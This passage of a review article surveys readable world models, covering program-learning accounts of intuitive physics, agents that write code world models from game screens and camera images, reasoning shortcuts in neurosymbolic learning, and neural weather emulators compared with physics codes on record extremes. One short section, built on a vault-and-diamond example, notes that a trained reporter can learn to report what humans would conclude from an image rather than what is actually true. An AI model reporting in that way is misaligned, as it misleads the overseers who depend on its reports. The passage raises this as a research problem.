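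An ordinary search has to find this program by chance, whereas these edits extract it from the examples. With 500,000 search steps per attempt, MPL and a similar model without the editing instructions both matched human performance. When Rule and colleagues cut the budget to 5,000 steps, MPL still learned at least 84 per cent as many rules, while the other model fell far behind. MPL stayed within the range of human performance with only 20 steps. Small budgets matter because people took about 15 seconds per answer, and they couldn't have tried thousands of ideas in that time if each took half a second or more to consider.

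### Mistakes a simulator would not make

Critics of the simulation theory have looked for mistakes that no simulator should make. In *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020), 60 people watched short clips of a ball falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped before the two could collide. On one viewing, people estimated the chance that the ball would end up on the grass, and on another, the chance that the cannonball would hit the ball *and* the ball would end up on the grass.

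The second event can't be more likely than the first, because whenever the second happens, the first does too. Yet people gave the second an average probability of 45 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the first. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. A person who ran ten simulations and counted the results could not make it, since every run with a collision and a landing on the grass is also a run with a landing on the grass. Running a few new simulations for each question could occasionally reverse the order, but chance would not reverse the averages across 60 people. The effect persisted in a second experiment with 180 people, which tested whether they had misunderstood the wording.

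*Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* replies that people may save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. A person asked only about the ball may leave out the cannonball and imagine the ball dropping into the hole. If the question mentions the cannonball, they simulate it too, including the collision that knocks the ball onto the grass. A model built on this idea fitted the data very well. Partial simulation would also explain why *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the fallacy in some set-ups and not in others, if the neglected object is easier to overlook in some scenes.

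The reply is convincing for this experiment, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a theory that allows any object to be left out of the simulation can fit many errors. It also requires something other than the simulator to decide which objects to include. Other errors may need a different explanation. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people often lose track of which object is which and predict events in the wrong order.

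Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, argue that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics. They point out that people's errors can depend on the task even when the physics is identical. People do extremely poorly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, but they are much more accurate when asked to place a bucket to catch it. People also sometimes reach an answer much sooner than a simulation would, as when a bouncing ball must hit a red target before a green one whatever path it takes.

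The mistakes in the pendulum drawings may not mean that physical intuition is inaccurate. A review, *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*, attributes similar mistakes about curved paths to the demands of the experiments, or to habits that work well in everyday action. But this doesn't explain the bouncing ball, where people seem to use a general argument instead of running a model.

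### Networks that generalise like people

Program models offer a natural explanation for how people combine familiar ideas in new ways. Someone who learns that "fep" means "three times" can apply it to any new word. In 2023, Brenden Lake, who had led the work on BPL, and Marco Baroni showed that a neural network can do this too. They used *meta-learning*, in which a network trains on many small learning problems until it can learn well from a few examples. Each problem was a tiny artificial language whose words stood for coloured circles and operations on them. When tested on a new language, people and the network both answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and the network made similar kinds of mistakes to people.

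The network has no explicit program for "fep", so combining concepts systematically does not prove that a learner stores programs. Programs did play a part in its training, though, because Lake and Baroni generated each language from a short set of formal rules. They also deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers. The experiment shows that a network can learn to combine concepts systematically from suitable practice, but not whether children get such practice.

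Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) found in *Human Stability Judgments are Mimicked by Deep Nets* that networks could also reproduce people's ratings of block towers without being trained to judge stability. This weakens an argument that Battaglia and colleagues made for simulation. They had shown that a physics engine predicted people's ratings better than combinations of simple features, such as a tower's height. A deep network can use far richer features, but it would still have to handle the changes of question, weight and obstacles that the physics engine handled.

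### Choosing the primitives

Another objection applies to all program models and recalls the "grue" puzzle. If researchers choose the basic operations, or *primitives*, after seeing what people find easy, they can make almost any model fit.

Rule and colleagues wrote 250 rules and tested the models on the 100 that a small set of primitives could express. They acknowledge that most of these suited the kinds of reasoning in MPL's editing instructions, and that every model would do better if its primitives included the answers. Similarly, Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on games written in the same description language that it used for its theories.

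Researchers can limit this freedom in several ways. BPL learned its pen movements from alphabets that did not appear in the test. Battaglia and colleagues chose the amount of noise to fit the first experiment, then kept it when they asked people which way a tower would fall. The model's prediction was within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89 per cent of the towers. Researchers can also compare different sets of primitives on the same human data, as Rule and colleagues recommend for their editing instructions.

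A model's failures can also show where its primitives differ from people's. Even with its largest search budget, MPL gave no correct answers for 12 of the 100 rules, including finding the largest number in a list, adding up a list and reversing one. People got each of these three right well over half the time, so they evidently have some way of thinking about these tasks that MPL lacks.

### A new program for each question

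A fixed set of primitives looks especially implausible for everyday reasoning, where almost anything can turn out to matter. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Lionel Wong and colleagues propose that people build a small model for each new situation. In their system, a language model selects the relevant considerations and writes a probabilistic program containing only those. The system then computes the answer using ordinary probabilistic inference.

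Suppose the language model is given a story in which a canoe team loses a race while carrying an extra passenger, and is asked how strong the paddlers are. It might write a program with variables for strength, effort and load, and a rule that combines them into speed. Conditioning the program on the loss would lower the estimate of the paddlers' strength, but by less than if they had raced without the passenger. The model would write a different program for a story about a broken paddle.

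Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about sports, some of which introduced details that nobody could have built into a fixed model in advance. The system's answers were closer to people's than those the same language model gave on its own, either directly or after reasoning step by step. This suggests that the division of labour partly reflects how people reason. The system's programs should also be easier to read than a complete world model, because they include only what is needed to answer the question.

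Having a language model propose the variables makes the problem of choosing primitives harder to see but does not remove it. The model learned from human writing, so it proposes variables such as "strength" and "effort". A good fit may show that human writing contains the concepts people use, which is useful for making readable models. It does not establish that people's minds contain probabilistic programs.

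### What a match with behaviour can establish

The comparisons are most useful for ruling out specific alternatives. People can't be judging towers by exact physics, because they are so wrong about the delicately balanced one. They also can't be learning list rules by trying every short program, because that would take too long.

Choosing between the remaining theories is much harder. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) warns that neural networks can match human accuracy on handwritten digits without learning or thinking as people do. The same is true of programs. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that noisy simulations match people's predictions on many tasks, but notes that a set of general rules might do as well. Similarly, neural networks can predict orbits without representing gravity.

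Response times can help show how people solved a problem when their answers alone would not. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided whether marks on two gears would meet as the gears turned. Someone who imagines the gears turning should take longer when the gears have further to turn, while someone who compares distances along the rims should not. The results largely followed this pattern, which suggests that people can use either method for the same question.

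Even if a program matched people's answers and timing perfectly, we wouldn't know whether they think in its vocabulary, because one can rewrite a program with different variables without changing its behaviour. Readability depends on that vocabulary. EMPA's rules use notions most people would recognise, such as pushing, destroying and picking up, but BPL's programs specify the control points of curves, which hardly anyone thinks about while writing a letter.

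People can learn a rule without being able to read code. Among Rule and colleagues' participants who described their background, 58 per cent had never programmed, so if they constructed programs in their heads, they could not have read the same programs in Python. This group averaged 49 per cent correct, compared with 53 per cent for those with substantial programming experience.

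## Experiments that start from pixels and sensor data

Most of the programs described so far never received an image, because a *perception front-end* had already supplied the values of their variables. The meaning of every variable in the program depends on this front-end, which may be an object detector, a human annotator or a game engine that exposes its internal state.

### A correct rule with a false input

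Take the vault with the diamond again, this time with a readable world model:

```python
state = {"locked": lock_sensor(),
         "diamond_inside": detector(camera_frame) > 0.5}

def step(state, action):
    s = dict(state)
    if action == "unlock":
        s["locked"] = False
    elif action == "take_diamond" and not s["locked"]:
        s["diamond_inside"] = False
    return s
```

Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a photograph of it, and the detector gives the photograph a score of 0.97. The program then predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault as long as the lock holds. Every line of `step` correctly describes how diamonds behave, but `diamond_inside` still prints as `True` even though the diamond is gone.

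Replay verification doesn't help, because it compares the predicted value with the detector's next value, and both are `True`. If a system learns the detector and the program together, even a useless pair can pass. For example, a detector that reports an empty room for every frame always matches a program in which nothing ever changes.

A detector trained on images that people have labelled is a trained reporter like the one that worried Christiano and colleagues. It can learn what people would conclude from the picture instead of what is in the vault. Labelled variables therefore don't remove the need for a trained reporter when their values come from such a detector.

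### An agent that writes its own object extractor

PoE-World takes its objects from a fixed detector. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, instead had an agent write the front-end itself while playing ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. The agent repeats four steps:

1. **Observe.** A Python function, the *extractor*, turns the new screen and the previous state into a list of objects. Each has an identity, a type and properties such as position, colour and rotation.
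2. **Hypothesise.** The agent updates its written notes on objects, rules and possible goals. It also updates a table that counts what each type of object did after each action.
3. **Program and check.** A language model writes the transition and reward functions, which must pass replay verification. After a mismatch, the language model may revise the extractor as well as the rules.
4. **Act.** A planner looks for actions that the program predicts will earn a reward. If it has no such plan, the agent experiments with objects it understands poorly. It abandons a plan as soon as a prediction fails.

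The agent uses the table of counts to detect when its state lacks a variable. Suppose it has pressed "right" ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed still four times. Courtis and colleagues assume that the games contain no chance, so the mixed result must have a hidden cause. The system measures how mixed the results are by their entropy, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely. It first adds one to each count to allow for small samples, so the proportions here are 7/12 and 5/12 and the entropy is 0.98.

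The language model might propose a new property, "wall on the right". If this property splits the records into six successful moves without a wall and four failed moves with one, the average entropy falls to 0.59. The system accepts a new property if the entropy falls by at least 0.05 and at least one group has three or more records with nearly identical outcomes. This lets the agent extend its ontology when the old one can't explain the records.

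On their own, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent on the public games and GPT-5.5 scored 0.5 per cent. The table shows their results with OPINE-World and those of the strongest rival agent in the comparison.

| Language model and agent | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Games completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, OPINE-World | 78.4% | 160 | 20 |
| Opus 4.8, OPINE-World without the table of counts | 58.2% | 126 | 12 |
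| GPT-5.5, OPINE-World | 84.3% | 176 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5, strongest rival | 63.7% | 146 | 14 |

The method's lead of about 20 points over the best rival is a fairer estimate of its power than the jump from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent. The jump overstates it, since Rodionov's agent had scored 59 per cent with the same model using only written notes.

Removing the table lowered Opus 4.8's score by another 20 points, mainly because the agent explored less widely. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full agent discovered 920 distinct effects and the agent without the table discovered 449. The programs written without the table still captured 96 per cent of the effects that agent had seen. After 400 actions per game, an agent that explored by sometimes approaching random objects scored 39 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the agent without the table and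 66 per cent for the full agent.

Courtis and colleagues also gave several versions of the system the same recorded play from one game and tested the resulting programs on new transitions. The full system predicted 84 per cent of these exactly, and a version without written notes predicted 67 per cent. A version that had to keep the rules for each type of object separate did worst, at 64 per cent, because many effects involved several objects at once. Results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so the ranking is tentative.

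None of these ablations tests the extractor separately. But the replay check constrains it, because the program has to predict the colour of every cell on the screen. An extractor that reported an empty room would fail immediately. The language model may exclude a timer from the check, but only if the timer occupies a strip no more than two cells wide.

### Asking a vision-language model

Robots need variables that are harder to extract from a grid of colours. In *VisualPredicator*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had a robot learn *predicates*, true-or-false statements about objects, in the form of short Python functions. These functions can query a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.

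The predicate `Holding` first checks the gripper's sensor. If the fingers are open, it returns false. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and asks a vision-language model whether the robot is holding the block. The model also receives the previous image and action, because the robot's arm may hide the block. Other predicates, such as `OnPlate`, need no image. `OnPlate` checks whether a block is on a plate, or on another block that is on the plate, and so on down the stack.

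The robot starts with almost no predicates and tries to carry out plans. The vision-language model proposes new predicates from the successes and failures, and a search keeps a small set that predicts when each of the robot's skills will work. In a coffee-making task, the search kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates, and failed plans fell from 800 to zero in eight rounds. In five simulated settings, the robot solved nearly all of the new tasks, which had more objects, and did about as well as it did with hand-designed predicates.

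The failures that learning could not fix came from perception. In one task, some blocks were too heavy to lift, and the researchers first made the blocks look like wood or metal so that the robot could distinguish them. The predicates `IsWood` and `IsMetal` were sensible, but the vision-language model could not evaluate them reliably. White and black blocks did not work either, so the researchers settled on green and red. They also had to supply `IsJugFilled` themselves because the model could not reliably detect whether a jug contained coffee.

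The search can drop an unreliable predicate, but then the program loses a distinction that the task may need. Liang and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each answer, such as 0.9 that the jug is full. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a later system with the same general approach, simplified perception to concentrate on learning richer models.

### Running a renderer backwards

*Inverse graphics* replaces the detector with a program that draws scenes. A probabilistic program chooses objects, places them and renders the image that a camera would record. Inference then looks for choices that would explain the real image:

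P(scene | image) ∝ P(scene) × P(image | scene)

BPL did this for handwritten characters. In 2015, Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues introduced Picture, a programming language for writing such models. *3DP3* (2021) applied probabilistic programming to three-dimensional scenes. A successor, *Bayes3D* (2023), uses images that also record the distance to each point. It can learn to recognise a new object from a few views, and it estimates the uncertainty in its interpretation of the scene.

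This approach could catch the thief if it had the right sensor. Suppose that, before any sensor reading, there is a 1 per cent chance that the object in the vault is a photograph. From a fixed angle, an ordinary camera may record the same image whether the object is real or a photograph, in which case the chance stays at 1 per cent. A depth camera would usually show that a photograph is flat.

| Scene | Prior | Chance of a flat reading | Product | Posterior |
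|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.10 |
| Photograph | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.90 |

The calculation works only if the program can draw photographs. If it can't, a diamond may remain the best available explanation, even if it fits badly. But a reader can find this gap by reading the list of objects the program can draw, which nobody can do with a detector's weights. A very poor fit could also be a sign that something is missing from the list.

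### A robot arm with the wrong elbow

Even when the front-end supplies the right variables, the program may use them wrongly. The researchers behind *VisualPatchWorld* gave language models recorded movements of a simulated arm with two links. Each record contained the angles of both joints and the position of the fingertip. The angles determine the position:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

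Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the shoulder and elbow, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the links, 0.12 metres each. When the arm is straight, turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians moves the fingertip 2.4 centimetres, up if the arm points right and to the left if it points up.

The team tried six earlier methods for writing code world models, including WorldCoder and PoE-World, with three language models each. Of the 18 programs, 17 loaded, and none contained a sine or cosine. The programs moved the fingertip directly, as if it were a free point. Such a rule can be nearly right over short stretches of recorded movement, but it works poorly for planning.

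The team's own method uses a language model to write six programs that differ in structure, fits their constants numerically and keeps the program that best predicts several steps ahead on held-out records. With Qwen3.5, this found the correct equations and estimated the link lengths to within 3 per cent. The arm reached its target in 84 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for the best earlier method using the same language model. Qwen3-Coder never produced the correct equations, and planning with its program worked no better than planning with one that predicts no movement. The success rate with Qwen3-Coder rose from 16 to 84 per cent when the prompt included a list of standard mechanisms that the model had written beforehand.

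After further revision, the Qwen3.5 program succeeded in every trial when the simulator supplied the variables. When an extractor computed them from camera images, the same program succeeded in 55 per cent of trials. The elbow can usually bend either way and leave the fingertip in the same place, and the extractor chose the wrong bend in 77 per cent of test frames. The researchers then made the extractor compare both bends with the image, and success returned to 100 per cent without any change to the program.

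They also tried a vision-language model as the extractor on a block-pushing task. It usually named the objects and their relations correctly, but its coordinates had a typical error of 236 pixels, compared with 1.8 for a colour-based method. That might be accurate enough for a predicate such as `Holding`, but not for calculating where a block will slide.

With the improved extractors and no access to the simulator's variables, the programs averaged 87.6 per cent success over four tasks. LeWM, a neural world model that learns from pixels, averaged 85.8 per cent with a different planner. LeWM was far better at pushing the block, succeeding 96 per cent of the time against 76 per cent for the programs. The programs also relied on extractors that the researchers had fitted to the colours and shapes in these scenes, which LeWM did not need.

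### Right answers from wrong symbols

A program can give the right answers even when its front-end misreads the scene. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in systems where a neural network turns an image into symbols and a fixed rule turns the symbols into an answer. Training normally uses only the answers, because labelling every symbol is expensive. The system can therefore learn symbols that have the wrong meaning but still produce the right answers, which is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

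Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums. It sees a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It could read the digits correctly, or it could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Only one of the 60 readings that fit both sums is right.

In a more serious example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two always makes the right decision, but it may give a red light as the reason for stopping when there is only a person in the road. If engineers later reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians that the network has classified as red lights.

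The general condition is simple. Let β be the rule and c the correct symbols for an image. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes a shortcut as a relabelling α that never changes the answer:

β(α(c)) = β(c)

If such a relabelling exists, the answers fit the correct reading and the relabelled one equally well. Marconato and colleagues prove that this remains true even with unlimited data and a perfect rule.

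Training rules out shortcuts only if every wrong reading produces a wrong answer somewhere in the training data. According to Marconato and colleagues, this depends on the rule, the range of examples, the readings the network can learn and the training objective. In the digit problem, adding the examples 4 + 4 = 8 and 2 + 2 = 4 leaves only the correct reading if the network reads each digit separately. A network that sees both digits together could still read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6 while reading 4 and 4 correctly. For the car, more examples under the same rule never help, because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Training on the ambulance's rule as well, or labelling the pedestrians directly, would separate the two.

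*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that checking whether swapping two symbols would change the answers is necessary, but not sufficient, to rule out a network that misreads symbols and still gets the answers right. Suppose a network learns to read the hand gestures in rock, paper, scissors only from who won. Swapping rock and paper gives wrong results, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock gets every result right.

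People wrote the rule in these examples, but a code world model usually has to learn its rules as well as how to read the input. This leaves more room for error, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong reading. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut and derives conditions that prevent it.

World models have one advantage in that they must predict many consequences of many actions. Pedestrians and traffic lights move differently, so a model that confused them would soon make mistakes. But a diamond and a photograph of it behave alike until somebody touches them, so a model can't learn to tell them apart from records of an undisturbed vault. Somebody would have to pick up the object to reveal the difference.

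### Code that keeps the state and a network that draws it

The perception problem largely disappears if the world is invented, because code can define the state and a neural network can draw it. *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a game in which a player kills the ruler of a city and leaves. Alliances and trade should keep changing while the city is off screen, which is hard for a video model that tracks the world mainly through the frames it has generated.

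In their design, a coding agent decides what such an event should cause and writes code for that outcome. Ordinary code handles routine updates, such as movement and collisions. A small program then draws a rough *proxy video* that shows where everything is and how the camera moves, and a video model turns it into detailed footage. Chen and colleagues trained the video model on gameplay recordings paired with proxy videos. Their evidence so far consists of examples that viewers can judge by eye.

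*Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026) describes a similar system, in which several coding agents build a lasting world and generative models draw it. The paper reports better results than earlier world models in a range of settings. According to the survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), the announcement of the world model Genie 4 names such hybrids as a future direction.

In these worlds, the code sets `door_open` to true, but the video model might still draw a closed door, and a player would believe the picture. The survey therefore recommends checking that the video shows each change in the state, but this check needs its own perception front-end.

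### From game screens to cameras

An ARC-AGI-3 screen has only 4,096 cells and no noise, so a program can try to predict every cell. A high-definition camera frame has about two million pixels, which change with the light and with any camera movement. No readable program will predict them all, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and the strict check that constrained OPINE-World's extractor can't be used here.

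The systems above also differ in how much help they had with perception:

| System | Images | Help with perception |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Atari screens | An object detector, patched by hand |
| OPINE-World | ARC-AGI-3 screens | A required format for object records |
| VisualPredicator | Simulated robot scenes | Object types and positions, and one predicate |
| VisualPatchWorld | Simulated control tasks | Extractors suited to each scene, one of them trained on 10,050 frames |

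Tests with real cameras have been modest. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which also learns visual predicates for planning, includes some real-world deployment. Curtis and colleagues' robot looked for an apple in two rooms. The research on reasoning shortcuts has used real dashcam images, but the rule in that task only determines whether the car may proceed and doesn't predict what will happen next. None of these projects learned a program for something as varied as a busy street.

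Liang and colleagues expect vision-language models to do better on real scenes than on their crude simulated ones, because real photographs look more like the training data. That is plausible for naming objects and simple relations, but less clear for judging exact positions or dealing with a jug whose contents the camera can't see.

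## Forecasting records in weather and protein structure

Meteorologists and protein chemists had working models of complex physical systems long before language models could write code. Neural networks are now compared with those models on public benchmarks, and the results give some idea of how much accuracy people lose by keeping a readable model.

### How a physics code forecasts the weather

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each one. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs, has boxes about 9 kilometres wide. Its equations apply Newton's laws to moving air and keep account of mass, heat and water. In the simplest scheme, wind carries heat from one box to the next like this:

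new temperature = old temperature + (wind speed × time step / box width) × (upwind temperature − old temperature)

If the wind blows at 10 metres per second and each time step is 450 seconds, the first bracket equals one half. A box at 20 °C with an upwind neighbour at 24 °C will then be at 22 °C after one step. The code repeats this calculation for every box and every step until it reaches the day of the forecast.

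Much of the weather, including droplets and small eddies, happens at scales too small for the grid, so the code approximates it with rules called *parameterisations*. In a classic example from 1969, Edwin Kessler assumed that once a cubic metre of cloud holds more than half a gram of water, a thousandth of the excess turns into rain each second. This rule is easy to read, but its two constants are rough estimates and real clouds have no such sharp threshold.

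The code also needs a starting state, but instruments don't measure every box. *Data assimilation* estimates this state by combining new observations with the latest short-range forecast, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. Suppose the forecast for a box is 20 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer in the box reads 22 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees because it measures only one spot. The best estimate gives the forecast four times the weight of the reading, which makes 20.4 °C. ECMWF does this for the whole globe at once and calls the result the *analysis*.

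Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an *ensemble* of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 10 of the 50 show record heat, the forecast probability of a record is 20 per cent.

### How an emulator learns

An *emulator* is a neural network trained to do the job of such a code. It usually learns from a *reanalysis*, which ECMWF makes by running one version of its assimilation system over decades of old observations. Most emulators use the ERA5 reanalysis, which has a value for every box at every hour. The years 1979 to 2017, sampled every six hours, provide about 57,000 states.

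GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a neural network that forecasts the weather and contains no equations for air or water. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions. To forecast ten days ahead, it runs this step 40 times, using its own output as input.

Training on squared error favors blurred forecasts. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two, a weak storm in both places. Later emulators therefore produce ensembles, which are sets of different possible forecasts. GenCast starts each forecast from random noise and refines it into a plausible state. ECMWF's AIFS ENS adds noise inside the network and trains on the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is the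 members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from each other. A lower score is better, so training favors members that are close to the outcome but still spread out enough to reflect the real uncertainty.

### From research to daily use

Huawei's Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, both from 2023, were among the first emulators to match or beat ECMWF's best single forecast, known as HRES. ECMWF put a single-forecast version of its emulator into daily use in February 2025 and the ensemble version in July. The US National Weather Service followed in December with its own emulators, one adapted from GraphCast. It also combined its learned and physics ensembles, and the combined ensemble did better than either alone on most measures.

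| Emulator | Year | Box width | Result against ECMWF's physics code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 2023 | 28 km | More accurate on 90% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast | 2024 | 28 km | Better ensemble on 97% of 1,320 targets |
| AIFS ENS | 2025 | 30 km | Up to 25% better for the upper air |
| WeatherNext 3 | 2026 | 11 km at the surface | Up to 40% lower error for temperature at weather stations |

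A target here is a combination of a variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The figures come from different tests, so they are a better guide to the direction of progress than to its size.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that, in the medium range, the single-forecast version is as accurate as IFS forecasts made 12 to 24 hours later. Forecasts have traditionally improved by about a day per decade, so this lead equals five to ten years of progress at that rate. The emulators also run quickly and use little energy. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, and ECMWF estimated that its emulator uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physics code. Neither figure includes training the network or making the analysis it starts from.

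AIFS ENS has 229 million parameters. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) lists its weaknesses as well as its gains. The physics ensemble was better at predicting wind measured at weather stations. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles predicted too little, and AIFS ENS fell further short, probably because of its coarser grid.

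Coarse resolution is no longer much of an objection to neural weather models. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator that matches the resolution of ECMWF's physics ensemble for surface weather and starts a new forecast every hour. Over six weeks in the summer of 2026, it beat the second version of AIFS ENS by roughly 10 per cent on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast. It also has faults that a physics code would not have. Faint hexagons from the network's internal mesh appear in its rain maps, and in single forecasts for weather stations the temperature can jump every six hours, where one network step ends and the next begins.

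By late 2026, emulators led on most standard scores for forecasts up to two weeks ahead. In December, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reported experimental emulators for forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

### Weather beyond the record

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary days, so they may hide poor forecasts of extremes. A neural network may struggle with a heatwave hotter than any in its training data, whereas the equations of motion still apply. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on the year 2020 in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used the highest and lowest ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017 for each grid box and month as the records to beat, and found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind.

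HRES had smaller errors on these cases than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third emulator, FuXi, at nearly all lead times. The emulators forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that emulators have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected emulators that produce ensembles to have the same problem.

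The main objection is that judging forecasts only on days when a record fell favours forecasters who predict extremes too often. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 36 °C and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 41 °C. An emulator that minimises squared error forecasts the average, 37 °C. On the days when the record falls, it is 4 degrees too low, while someone who always forecasts 41 °C is exactly right. Over all such days, however, the emulator's average squared error is 4, compared with 20 for the person who always forecasts 41 °C. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and ran further checks, including one on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

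In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang and colleagues then counted false alarms as well as misses. Zhang also led the first study. The table gives the later study's results for record heat over land in 2022.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
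| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecasts more records partly because it forecasts so many. It came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken. On a score that also counts false alarms, it came last at longer lead times, though that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. The models' forecasts contained about the same amount of information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained somewhat less. The models differed mostly in how readily they forecast a record, and whether a miss is worse than a false alarm depends on who uses the forecast.

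Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty because they give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with the physics-based IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, all 50 physics forecasts for London were too cool even 12 hours ahead.

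These results depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues scored them against ECMWF's operational analysis, on which both emulators had trained. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble was better at some times of day. Against weather station observations, a more independent test, WeatherNext 2 was still ahead on records, by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours.

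*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts further beyond the old records and included cold and wind. Two days ahead, four emulators beat the physics ensemble by 18 to 34 per cent at the heat record itself. At two local standard deviations beyond it, the lead was 55 to 62 per cent, but only 28 cases of such heat occurred. Most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics ensemble predicted such heat eight times too often. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's. For extreme wind, one emulator was worse than the ensemble throughout, and two others fell slightly behind it at ten days.

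Emulators can therefore forecast heat beyond the historical record, and mostly cold too. It is still unclear whether they can do the same for the most violent weather, because Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and Rasp and colleagues stopped their rain tests at 4 millimetres in six hours, far below the rainfall of a storm like Hans. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that a local record is a weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature that would be a record in London may already be in the network's training data from Madrid.

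### The physics inside the emulators

Emulators depend on the physics codes more than their scores suggest. ERA5 comes from an older version of the IFS, and most emulators start each forecast from the current IFS analysis. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS with new models of the ocean and sea ice. Its emulator performed worse when started from the new analysis, so ECMWF had to update both on the same day. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining the emulator with five months of data from early versions of the new code. Even after retraining, its errors in Arctic surface temperature rose by up to 30 per cent when measured against the analysis, though the increase was less evident against real observations.

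Some newer systems reduce this dependence. WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images directly and trains on station readings, but it still needs the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that needs neither an analysis nor a reanalysis. It steps through the last 30 hours of observations to build its own internal state, then forecasts from that state. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports a regional system that learns only from observations and competes with operational physics codes. The paper also describes a significant gap between those codes and other observation-only systems. The leading global emulators still rely on physics for part of their input. ECMWF is making a successor to ERA5, with the first data due towards the end of 2027.

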